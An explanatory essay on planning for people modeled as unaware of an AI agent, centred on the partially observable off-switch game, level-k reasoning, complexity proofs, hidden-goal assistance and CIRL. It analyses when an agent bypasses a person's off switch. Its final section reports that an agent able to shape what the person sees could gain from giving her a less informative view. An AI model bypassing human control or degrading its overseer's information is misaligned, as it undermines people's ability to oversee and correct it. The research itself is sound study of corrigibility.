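# Planning for people who are assumed not to know that an AI agent is there

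## What it means to assume that a person does not know the agent is there

Robots, driving systems and software assistants work around people and need to predict what those people will do. This is hard when the people are also watching the machine, because each side's best choice then depends on what the other is about to choose. Designers often simplify the problem by modeling the person as someone who chooses as if the machine did not exist. She may still be sensible and good at her job, but she draws no conclusions from what the machine does and makes no allowance for it.

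Suppose a woman is assembling a cabinet in a workshop. She will soon need a clamp, which is either on a shelf by the door or in a drawer at the far end of the room, and she hasn't seen where. A robot by the door has a camera pointed at the shelf. If the clamp is there, the robot can bring it to her or stay put. Bringing it saves her a walk if she wants the clamp next, but only gets in her way if she wants the glue next.

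A *policy* is a rule that gives a choice for each thing its owner might observe. Her policy could be to walk to the shelf once the joint is ready, and to try the drawer if the shelf is empty. The robot's could be to bring the clamp whenever the camera shows it. The robot's *best response* is the robot policy with the highest expected payoff when her policy is held fixed. Expected payoff is the average payoff over everything that might be the case. The *optimal pair* is the two policies that together give the highest expected payoff.

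The designer in this example scores the robot only by how well things go for the woman, so she and the robot have a *shared payoff*. Each of them sees only part of the state of the world, which is called *partial observability*. She knows which joint comes next, and the robot's camera covers the shelf. In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent share one payoff that the agent does not fully know at the start. For example, the robot cannot tell whether she wants the clamp or the glue.

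Now suppose she knows the robot's policy. If the joint is ready and the robot has stayed put, she can infer that the shelf is empty and go straight to the drawer. An *aware* person makes this inference, while an *unaware* person walks to the shelf, finds it empty and turns back.

### The off-switch game and the rule for an unaware person

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, turned this difference into a formal rule, as part of a study of when an AI assistant would let a person switch it off. Garber and colleagues published a shorter text in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in April 2025. They started from an earlier off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017). In that game the person knows everything the agent knows, so the agent loses nothing by leaving the decision to her. The newer game gives each side information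 that the other may lack. It runs like this:

1. Chance picks a state of the world, S, with odds that both parties know. The person and the agent each receive a private observation that depends on the state.
2. The agent takes a fixed action at once, shuts itself down, or *defers*, which means that it waits for the person to decide.
3. If the agent has deferred, the person says ON, and the action goes ahead, or OFF, and it does not.
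4. Both receive the same payoff: u_act(S) if the action went ahead, u_off(S) if it did not.

If the agent acts at once, it bypasses the off switch. The payoff depends only on the state and on whether the action went ahead, so asking the person first does not lower it. The person and the agent both know the rules, and the game ends after one round.

The running example is a person who wants to delete some files. Her computer has version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal odds, and only she can see which. The agent holds a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, again with equal odds, and only the agent can see which. Leaving the code alone pays 0. Running it pays as follows:

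| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

An unaware person follows Definition 6.1 of the paper. She works out the expected gain from the action, given her own observation and nothing else:

- ON if E[u_act(S) − u_off(S) | her observation] > 0
- OFF if E[u_act(S) − u_off(S) | her observation] < 0

If the average is exactly zero, she may say either ON or OFF. With version 1.0, the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so she says OFF. With version 2.0, the average of −1 and +5 is +2, so she says ON.

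The average covers every state that fits what she sees, but it leaves out the evidence that the agent asked her. Suppose the agent runs legacy code immediately and defers only when the code is modern. A person who knows this can conclude from the question alone that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe deferring as a form of implicit communication that conveys one bit of information to anyone who knows the agent's policy.

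With the payoffs in the table, the extra bit changes none of her answers. Even if she were sure that the code is modern, she would still say OFF with version 1.0 and ON with version 2.0. The bit matters if one entry changes. Suppose legacy code wrecks the disk on version 2.0, for a payoff of −6 instead of −1. For the unaware person with version 2.0, ON now averages −0.5 (from −6 and +5), so she says OFF, just as she does with version 1.0. Because she always refuses, deferring to her earns zero, and the agent cannot average more than zero by acting alone either. With an aware partner, the same agent can shut down on legacy code and defer on modern code. She can then safely say ON whenever she has version 2.0, and the pair earns 5 in one case out of four, or 1.25 on average.

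The agent does take account of the unaware person. Definition 6.2 pairs her policy with the agent's best response to it. (The printed definition has "A-aware" where the sense requires "A-unaware", A being the agent.) She chooses her policy without reference to the agent and never revises it, so the agent can treat her as part of the environment. This makes a good plan much easier to find.

"Unaware" is a slightly odd word for a person who says ON or OFF, because she has evidently noticed that something is asking. Garber and colleagues describe her as a person of limited reasoning who ignores the agent's choice when she makes her own. Their rule specifies how she chooses but not what she knows, so people's behavior can match it for quite different reasons.

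### Four situations behind one assumption

In the simplest case, the assumption is true. The woman at the cabinet does not know that there is an agent, because she has her back to the door and nobody has mentioned a robot. The assumption may not stay true for long. Once a clamp arrives on her bench, she knows that something brought it, and the agent can no longer rely on her ignorance. Only an agent that works out of her sight can rely on it repeatedly.

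People also ignore others they know are there. *Averting Economic Collapse and the Solipsism Bias* describes an investment experiment in which each subject's prospects depended on whether the others kept investing. In theory, even a subject with only good results should eventually stop, because others with worse results will quit. Instead, subjects invested after good experiences, held back after failures, and disregarded the bad experiences that others might have had. As a result, investment held up and the predicted collapse never came, so ignoring other people can even be beneficial. Such a person is harder for an agent to predict than one who does not know the agent is there, because she can start reading the agent's behaviour as soon as she has a reason to pay attention, without learning anything new.

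Sometimes the assumption enters through the data without anyone choosing it. An engineer records people reaching for tools or crossing a hall with no robot present, and fits a model that predicts their next movement. The model may be very accurate under those conditions. When a robot is added to the hall, the model still predicts how people would move without it, even if everyone there is staring at the robot. The error comes from the difference between the conditions in which the data were recorded and those in which the model is used.

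A person may also know of the agent but have the wrong idea of what it does. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, measured such a mismatch. In April 2024 they had 72 students play a three-person guessing game for money, first against other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude v2. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins, so it makes sense to guess low if one expects the others to. The students' mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, to the experimenters' surprise, to cooperate, but both models had picked 50.

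The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. Both models are long out of date. Every student also played them after the rounds against people, so practice may account for some of the drop. Still, the students seem to have adjusted their guesses to how they expected the models to play, which was not how the models actually played.

The assumption that a person does not know the agent is there combines two claims: that her policy stays the same whatever policy the agent adopts, and that it is the policy she would follow if she were alone. The first can be true without the second. A person with a settled but wrong idea of the agent has a fixed policy, at least until she sees the agent at work, but it is not the one she would follow alone. An agent can still compute a best response to her, but its designer would need data on how people behave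 around the agent they imagine, because recordings of people working alone would give the agent a wrong model of her.

### The unaware person as a level-1 reasoner

Game theorists use *level-k* reasoning to describe people who think about others only to a limited depth. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. In some versions, a player responds to a mixture of the levels below her. Garber and colleagues place the unaware person at level 1 in the full version of their paper, but they dropped the passage from the conference text.

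Placing the person at level 1 makes sense if her partner is an agent that chooses at random between acting, shutting down and deferring, regardless of what it has observed. A question from that agent carries no information, so the best she can do is average over every state that fits her own observation, which is Definition 6.1. An agent that gives the best response to her is then at level 2.

In the off-switch game, the person gives the same answer whether she thinks the agent chooses at random or never thinks of the agent at all. This is partly because of the particular game, and the two assumptions would lead to different behavior in a narrow corridor. She would slow down or keep to the wall if she expected a stranger to move about at random, but not if she believed the corridor was empty.

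The classic evidence on how many people reason at level 1 comes from guessing games. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran sessions of 15 to 18 players who each named a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for the number closest to p times the average. If p is below 1, the only equilibrium (a set of guesses where no player can gain by changing only their own) is for everyone to name zero. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player names 50p and a level-2 player 50p², which for p = 2/3 comes to about 33 and 22. In the sessions with p at 1/2 or 2/3, nobody named zero in the first round. Almost half of the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and only 6 to 10 percent reached level 3 or beyond. Players named lower numbers in later rounds, but Nagel found that their reasoning did not get deeper, and the most common depth stayed at 2.

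It is hard to tell from one guess in one game how a person reached it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, therefore had 88 subjects play 16 different games, with new partners and no feedback between games. Each player had her own permitted range and target, such as 0.7 or 1.5 times the partner's guess, so that different ways of reasoning produced clearly different series of guesses. In their version, a level-1 player treats all the partner's possible guesses as equally likely. The guesses of 43 subjects matched one rule exactly in at least seven games. Of these, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. When they added the record of which figures each subject had looked up and a test for categories they might have missed, level 1 was still the most common category, with 29 of the 88 subjects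 against 14 at level 2, and 33 subjects fitted no category well.

Garber and colleagues think findings like these show that they were right to assume the person does not know the agent is there. I wouldn't go that far on these numbers alone.

The results support only part of the claim. Level 1 was the largest group in one of the two experiments, but many players in both reasoned at level 2. A level-2 player forms a view of how the other side thinks, which the unaware person is assumed not to do. The subjects were also giving first answers to unfamiliar puzzles, whereas someone who has used an assistant for a month has had time to learn when it asks and when it does not.

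Lecture slides from Columbia University list further problems with level-k models. The theory does not specify what level 0 does, so the analyst has to assume it. Georganas and colleagues (2013) also had the same subjects play two kinds of game and found no correlation between their estimated levels in the two. If that holds widely, level 1 describes how a person handles a particular situation, so a designer cannot permanently classify users as level 1 or not.

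### Games in which one player has no idea that another exists

A level-1 player at least has an opponent in mind, but economic theory also has models of more literal ignorance. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, study games in which a player may not know that certain moves are possible. In their opening example, player A can stop at once, which gives each player 1, or pass the turn to player B. B then has two possible replies, one that leaves A with 0 and another that would make passing worthwhile for A. If A is unaware of the second reply, A stops at once. Ordinary equilibrium analysis misses this because it assumes that A considers a possibility that A "cannot even contemplate".

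The remedy is to write down the game as the modeller sees it, along with every game that some player might take to be the real one. Each player has a strategy for every game she might believe in, and in a generalized equilibrium each strategy is a best response within that game. Halpern and Rêgo's conditions allow a player's version to contain fewer players than the true game. Feinberg, whose earlier work they discuss, likewise describes each player by the moves and the players he is aware of. A person in such a model can lack even the concept of the agent, because the game she thinks she is playing has no robot in it.

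This is a stricter condition than Definition 6.1, which a person can satisfy while looking straight at the robot. It also lets awareness grow during play, which a one-round rule cannot represent. A move may reveal to the other side that such moves exist. Halpern and Rêgo also allow for a player who suspects that there is some move she cannot name. They add a "virtual" move to her version of the game, with her best guess at what follows from it. The cabinet maker who keeps finding her clamp on the wrong side of the room could suspect such a move without ever having seen the robot.

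### Why researchers make the assumption

Few researchers who model a person as unaware think that people are always unaware. Garber and colleagues give three reasons for the assumption. One is that the optimal pair of policies can be too hard to find, while the unaware person's policy and the best response to it are easy to work out. Another is that a person with limited reasoning is more realistic than a flawless game player, and the guessing games are relevant to this reason.

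Their remaining reason is that an unaware person can serve as a control, because she ignores every message from the agent, including anything she could infer from being asked a question. If the agent still behaves strangely with such a partner, signalling cannot be the cause. This control is useful even if no real person resembles her, whereas the appeal to realism depends on how people actually behave.

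Designers of robots that move through crowds also assume out of caution that people do not know the robot is there. Under this assumption, the robot has to find a path that is safe even if nobody steps aside.

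## How the assumption makes the search for a plan easier

To find the optimal pair, a planner has to choose two policies at once. In the off-switch game, whether the agent should defer on modern code depends on how the person will answer, and her best answer depends on which code the agent defers on. The person has two possible answers for each observation she might make, and the agent has three possible moves for each of its own. With 20 possible observations each, there are 2^20 × 3^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, pairs of policies. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would need more than a century to check them all.

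The task is somewhat easier than the count makes it look, because the agent's best response to any one of her policies is quick to compute. The planner therefore only has to go through her 2^20 policies, about a million, which is feasible. But each further observation she could make doubles that number, and with 60 observations in total it passes 10^18.

The shortcut of starting with some policy and improving one side at a time can get stuck. In the version of the file-deletion example in which legacy code wrecks the disk, if the agent starts by always deferring, her best policy is to refuse every time. Neither side can then gain by changing alone, so the search stops at zero, although another pair of policies earns 1.25. The search can also get stuck at 0.75, where the agent defers only on legacy code and she says ON only with version 1.0.

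### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

In an appendix to the full version of their paper, Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether some pair of policies earns at least a given amount is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A proposed pair is easy to check by adding up the payoffs over every combination of observations, of which there are 400 in the 20-by-20 case.

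A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of work have produced no fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP.

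The proof starts from MAX-CUT, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given a set of points, some of them joined by lines, the task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run from one group to the other. Garber and colleagues turn any such network into an off-switch game:

1. Chance draws two of the n points, possibly the same one twice. The person sees the first and the agent sees the second.
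2. If the action goes ahead, it pays n² when a line joins the two points, −n⁴ when they are the same point, and 0 otherwise. Not acting pays 0.

The penalty is so large that a good agent never acts without asking, because whatever point it sees, the person may have the same one. For the same reason, the points where the person says ON and the points where the agent defers must form two separate groups. Any point left over can join either group without reducing the number of lines between them. Each draw has a probability of 1/n² and each line between the groups gives a payoff of n², so each of these lines adds exactly 1 to the expected payoff. The expected payoff of the best pair of policies therefore equals the largest number of lines that any division into two groups can have between them.

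With a triangle, for example, the action is worth 9 if the two points drawn are joined by a line and −81 if they are the same point, and the nine possible draws are equally likely. If she says ON at point 1 and the agent defers at points 2 and 3, the action goes ahead in two of the nine draws and the pair averages 2. No division of a triangle does better, because at least one line always has both ends in the same group. If the agent also deferred at point 1, the pair's average would fall by 9.

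A program that quickly found the optimal pair in every off-switch game would therefore solve MAX-CUT quickly for every network. This result concerns the worst case, and many games are easy. The file-deletion example has only 36 pairs to check.

### Solving for the person first and the agent second

An unaware person removes the circularity, so Garber and colleagues can compute the two policies one after the other:

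1. For each thing she might observe, work out her answer from the average gain, as before, and count a tie as ON.
2. For each thing the agent might observe, work out the expected payoff of acting, of shutting down and of deferring, given her answers from step 1. The agent takes the best of the three.

In step 2 she is part of the environment, like a switch that comes up ON or OFF with known odds. (The printed version of this step has the agent act whenever acting beats deferring, even if shutting down would be better still. Comparing all three averages corrects this and takes no longer.)

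Both steps take polynomial time because her answer to each observation can be chosen separately and, once her answers are fixed, so can each of the agent's moves. If each combination of observations is one state, a case with 20 observations on each side needs 400 terms for her averages and 1,200 for the agent's, or 1,600 in total. With 40 observations on each side, the total grows fourfold to 6,400 terms, while the number of policy pairs grows from about 10^15 to about 10^31.

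Step 2 would work just as well with any other fixed policy. A designer who had a record of how someone usually answers could skip step 1 and compute the best response to the record. Without a record, the designer can assume that the person is unaware of the agent and derive the person's policy from the payoffs and the odds alone.

In the original file-deletion example, where legacy code on version 2.0 costs only 1, the unaware person says OFF with version 1.0 and ON with version 2.0. The agent then looks at each type of code:

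- With legacy code, acting averages +1 (from +3 and −1), deferring averages −0.5, because she lets the code run only where it fails, and shutting down pays 0. The agent runs the code.
- With modern code, acting averages 0 (from −5 and +5), deferring averages +2.5, because she stops the code that would crash her computer, and shutting down pays 0. The agent defers.

The two types are equally likely, so the pair earns (1 + 2.5)/2 = 7/4. She has only four possible policies in this game, which makes it easy to see whether an aware person could have done better:

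| Her answer with 1.0 / 2.0 | Agent's best move on legacy code | Agent's best move on modern code | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF / ON | act (+1) | defer (+2.5) | 1.75 |
| ON / OFF | defer (+1.5) | act or shut down (0) | 0.75 |
| ON / ON | act or defer (+1) | any (0) | 0.5 |
| OFF / OFF | act (+1) | any (0) | 0.5 |

The unaware person's policy is the one in the top row, so the assumption causes no loss here, but in the wrecked-disk version the loss is the whole 1.25.

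The designer can't tell from the two steps which kind of game she has, because measuring the loss exactly requires finding the optimal pair. But she can calculate an upper limit on what any pair can earn with little computation. No pair can earn more than it would by acting in every state where acting is beneficial and in no others, which in the file-deletion game would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The two-step plan earns 1.75, so she knows without further search that it is at most 0.25 short of the optimum. In the wrecked-disk version, the limit is also 2 but the plan earns nothing, so she knows only that the loss is at most 2.

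### Interactions that last many steps

Most assistants do more than ask a single question, and researchers usually model the longer interaction as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the decision-maker sees the state of the world and acts, and the next state and a payoff depend on that action and on chance. If the decision-maker sees only part of the state, the problem is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. If two or more decision-makers share a payoff but each sees something different, it is a *decentralized* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP.

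Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, established how much harder the last of these is. The results are for a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states:

| Problem | Who decides, and on what | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | one party that sees the whole state | polynomial time |
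| POMDP | one party that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete: needs only polynomial memory, but probably more than polynomial time |
| Dec-POMDP | two or more parties that see different things | NEXP-complete: no polynomial-time method exists |

The last entry is a stronger result than the one for the off-switch game, because NEXP provably contains problems that no polynomial-time method can solve. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method for the two-party problem to take doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a POMDP.

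Finding a plan is hard partly because a policy has to give an action for every possible history of observations, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 histories after ten steps, so even writing the policy down takes exponential time. A single decision-maker can condense a history into a *belief*, a probability for each state the world might be in. Two parties who have seen different things share no such belief, so each has to allow for everything the other might have seen.

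Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle. Each party learns the location of a randomly chosen square on a large grid, one binary digit at a time, and then names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correct tiling, for instance if neighbouring tiles do not fit together or if both parties had the same square but named different tiles. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. A square takes so few digits to specify that a game of 40 steps is enough for a grid of more than a million squares, and finding a good pair of policies for that game is as hard as tiling the entire grid.

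Fixing the person's policy turns the two-party problem back into a POMDP for the agent. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses that treating another party as part of the environment is exactly right if that party's policy stays the same, but fails if both parties are learning at once. A plan that was perfect for someone's habits in March may be poor by June if she has become used to the agent in the meantime.

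Over many steps, the size of the agent's problem also depends on how much information is needed to predict the person's next move. If that move depends on everything she has seen so far, the state must include all of it. Someone must also supply her policy, and step 1, working out what she would do alone, is no longer a simple average. It is an MDP if she sees everything that matters and a POMDP if she does not. In the second case the designer has two hard problems, but they are still easier than the joint one because he can solve them in sequence.

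Some two-party problems are far easier than the worst case. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes that range in difficulty from NEXP to polynomial time. The easier ones include some problems in which each party's actions affect only its own part of the world. A helper seldom meets that condition, because its purpose is to change the situation of the person it helps.

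### Assistants that infer a hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents a general model of computer assistants, called a *hidden-goal MDP*, that assumes the user's policy is fixed. At the start of an episode, the user picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list. She and the agent then take turns acting. The agent sees the state of the world and everything she does, but not the goal.

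Her policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability that she takes action a when the world is in state s and her goal is g. It does not have to be a good policy. After each of her actions, the agent updates its probability for every goal:

P(g | history so far) ∝ P(g | history before the action) × π(a | s, g)

Suppose a user wants either her tax folder or her photos, with equal probability. The probability that she opens "Documents" first is 0.9 if she wants the tax folder and 0.3 if she wants the photos. If she opens "Documents" first, the probability that she wants the tax folder rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

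The agent can update its beliefs more easily when the person's policy is fixed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game, the robot's change of belief after seeing an action depends on the person's entire policy, because the robot has to know how likely she was to take that action under every other goal she might have had. In the hidden-goal model, those likelihoods are a fixed table. If she adjusted her behaviour to how the agent would interpret it, the table would change with every plan the agent considered.

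Unlike the woman with her back to the door, the user in this model reacts to what the agent has done, because her choice depends on the current state of the world. If a door is open, she walks through. But she does not consider the history or the future, so she does not ask why the door was open or wait in the hope that the next one will open too. This behavior fits both an unaware person and someone who has noticed the agent and accepts its help without planning for it.

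Fern and colleagues found that the model is still hard to solve. It is PSPACE-complete even when every action has only one possible outcome, whereas a general POMDP with that restriction is only NP-complete. The user's unpredictability replaces the randomness removed from the outcomes. But their proof uses unusual cases in which the user's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, and real users tend to reveal their goals quickly.

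They therefore defined a narrower model in which each of the user's actions has a matching *helper action*, such as opening the door she is about to use or offering a shortcut to a folder. The pair receives a reward of 1 each time she takes the action that the agent has just prepared, and there is no penalty for a useless offer. In this model the user notices the agent, looks at each offer and accepts it whenever it matches something she would have considered good without help. She judges actions as she would if she were alone, but the offer determines which of several equally good actions she takes. Her policy is fixed, but recordings of her working alone would not fully describe it.

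Finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even in this narrower model, but a simple rule does nearly as well. The agent keeps a list of the goals that fit the person's behaviour so far and makes the offer that would suit the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. If she declines, the agent removes every goal that the offer would have suited and every goal that her actual choice does not fit. Each refusal eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so with 64 equally likely folders, the agent makes at most six useless offers before it knows the right one. In general, the expected number of refusals is no more than the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the agent is at the start.

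The guarantee depends on the user accepting every suitable offer. If she never looks at a good shortcut, or turns it down because she distrusts the software, the agent will rule out her real goal. For practical use, Fern and colleagues dropped the acceptance rule, went back to the general model, and combined the updated goal probabilities with a short look ahead. They considered general POMDP methods too slow for an assistant that has to respond while its model of the user is still changing.

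A later system for household help, *NOPA* (2023), has the same structure. Both parties can see the world, and the only thing hidden from the helper is the other party's goal, which the helper infers from that party's actions so far.

### Making the problem smaller while the person stays aware

A two-party problem can also be reduced to a one-party problem without treating the person as part of the environment. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied an assistance game, called CIRL, in which the person knows what she wants and the robot does not. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, so her goal is the only private information in the game. They describe Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model as a special case of CIRL, except that it treats the human as part of the environment. In CIRL she is a second decision-maker,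 who may choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it.

The reduction relies on an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both parties can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that covers every goal she might have, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". She follows the part of the rule for her own goal. The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial information, so the problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state is the state of the world and the person's goal, and does not have to include what each party has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that the robot does not need to store the history, because its current probabilities for the goals contain all the information it needs to choose an action.

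The difficulty now lies in the number of actions. If the person has |A_H| possible actions and there are |Θ| possible goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator has to combine every rule with each of the robot's |A_R| actions. In a kitchen with three ingredients, where the person and the robot can each add one ingredient or wait, two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 combinations per step, six give 16,384 and ten give more than four million.

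The plan also works only as well as the human and the agent coordinate. The calculation assumes that a designer can set both policies, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is "clearly infeasible in reality" with a human partner. They still model the human as a player in the game because acting as if she were alone is generally not the best she can do.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of the extra actions. A Bellman update, the basic step in planning backwards from the end, computes the value of a plan now from the values of what could follow. Since the person in CIRL knows both the state and her goal, she can work out what each of her actions is worth once she knows how the robot will respond to it. The planner therefore does not have to search through rules for choosing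 her actions. For each candidate robot plan, it computes her best action for each goal and discards the others.

A sandwich takes one meat and two breads, and soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat first and then copy her, adding bread if she added bread and tomatoes if she added tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich and adds bread, the robot completes it by adding the second bread on the next step. If she wants soup and adds a tomato, the robot adds the second tomato while she adds the bread. Finding her best action for each recipe takes eight comparisons, four actions for each of two recipes, whereas the coordinator had 16 rules to consider. With six recipes, it takes 24 comparisons, against 4,096 rules.

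In formal terms, the value of a robot plan σ in state s is

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)

R is the immediate payoff and γ discounts later ones. T is the probability of moving to state s′, a_R is the robot's current action, and v(a_H) is the plan the robot follows after seeing her do a_H. The "max" represents her choice, which the planner now calculates. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal and that each step of planning takes less computation by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

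In tests set in a kitchen with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory beyond that. The new method took 0.07 and 0.11 seconds, and it solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The gains were less clear for approximate methods, which designers need for larger problems. With four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted method scored 0.63 on average, against 0.51 and 0.43 for two others, but the scores varied so much that their ranges overlap. A real user might also want a much wider range of things than the handful of recipes tested.

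The new update can handle a person who is not perfectly rational, because the planner can replace the "max" with any known rule that depends on how much each action is worth to her, such as one where she usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Her estimate of that worth must still account for what the robot will do next, so she has to know the robot's plan, or at least act as though she does. The hidden-goal model does not require the person to know anything about the plan.

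In CIRL, assuming that the person is unaware saves the planner little, because Malik and colleagues' update also leaves a one-party problem, in which the planner chooses only among the robot's own actions. That update does not apply to the off-switch game, because the person there lacks information too. She cannot see the code, so she cannot work out the value of ON without knowing for which kinds of code the agent defers, and that is the part of the plan the planner is still trying to find. In this game, assuming that she is unaware saves the planner from an NP-hard search.

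## What the agent does when the person ignores it

Since an unaware person learns nothing from being asked, the agent cannot get a better answer out of her by choosing its moments. It is left with a simple comparison. If she would say ON, asking her has the same result as acting at once, so the two differ only in the cases where she would refuse. In the same way, asking differs from shutting down only where she would agree. Write G for the gain from the action, u_act(S) − u_off(S), and 1(…) for a number that is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. For each thing the agent might observe:

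- Acting beats deferring if E[G × 1(she says OFF) | the agent's observation] > 0.
- Shutting down beats deferring if E[G × 1(she says ON) | the agent's observation] < 0.

If neither condition holds, the agent defers. If both hold, it acts or shuts down, whichever is worth more. So the agent bypasses an unaware person when it expects her refusals to be mistakes on average.

### How people respond when software defers to them

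Some prediction software already defers in a similar way, withholding its prediction in doubtful cases and leaving them to a person. Developers have mostly evaluated such software by simulation, using decisions that people had made without it. This assumes that people who have just been told the software is deferring decide as they would if there were no software.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. They read the first three cases without software. In the other six, one group saw a prediction for every condition, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you"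 in place of some predictions. About 89 percent of the withheld predictions were wrong.

For the conditions at issue, clinicians who worked alone left out a needed treatment 31 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent after the message. The rate of unneeded treatment hardly changed, at 40 and 41 percent. Overall accuracy was 62 percent without software and 55 percent after the message, but the difference was not statistically significant.

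The message wasn't meant to suggest that the patient was healthy, and before continuing, clinicians had to acknowledge that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took the message to mean there was no diagnosis, or that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the group that had used such tools also included more physicians and older people. All the clinicians also did the cases without software first, so the order may explain some of the change.

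An earlier experiment found that people did better when a message told them the software had deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The software had deferred on all 80, but the message appeared with only half of them. Participants were right 61.9 percent of the time with the message, which reported only the deferral, and 58.4 percent of the time without it. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a warning that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They doubt that the result would hold for other tasks. The participants also knew throughout that software was involved, so the 58.4 percent is not strictly a measure of people working alone.

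People seem to infer something from being asked, but not necessarily what the agent's policy implies. Definition 6.1 would predict the clinicians' answers somewhat inaccurately, and a model of a perfectly aware person might too. It is safer to base predictions on a record of how people answer when software asks them than on either of these.

### When better information for the person lowers the payoff

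In the off-switch game, an unaware person's answers depend only on what she sees, so what she sees matters a great deal. Garber and colleagues show this with a game of six equally likely states. The person sees the row, the agent sees the column, and not acting has a payoff of 0.

| | Column A | Column B | Average of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

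An unaware person says ON in row 1 and OFF in rows 2 and 3. In column A, her two refusals give up a gain of 2 but avoid a loss of 4, so the agent does better by asking than by acting. In column B, both refusals avoid a loss. The agent therefore asks in both columns, the action goes ahead only in row 1, and the pair earns 1/3 on average.

She would earn the same without the agent. The agent's observation could help in row 2, where the action is worth taking in column A and harmful in column B. The agent could shut down in column B and ask only in column A, which would make ON the right answer in that row. But she would still say OFF in row 2, and the pair's payoff would fall to 1/6.

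This selective policy works with an aware person. She knows that a question means column A, so she says ON in rows 1 and 2, and the pair earns (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. The agent has three moves in each of two columns, which makes nine policies. None of the other eight earns more than 1/3, even with her best answers to it.

Now suppose the person's screen gets worse, so she can no longer tell row 1 from row 2. The average over those four states is +1/4, so an unaware person says ON in both rows. The agent responds by asking in column A and shutting down in column B, where her ON would gain 1 in row 1 and lose 3 in row 2. The unaware pair now earns 1/2.

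| What she can see | Alone | Unaware, with the agent | Aware, with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rows | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only whether it is row 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The sharper view is worth more if she works alone, but the blurred view is worth more if the agent is helping her unnoticed. OFF in row 2 is the right answer when she decides everything herself and the wrong one when her partner screens out column B. The blurred view happens to lead her to the answer she would choose if she knew about the agent.

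This example proves that in some games, better information for an unaware person lowers the pair's payoff (Proposition 6.3(b)). Garber and colleagues conclude that an agent that can choose what she observes could have an incentive to give her the less informative view. The example does not depend on the exact value of −3, because any number between −4 and −2 would give the same two payoffs, 1/3 and 1/2.

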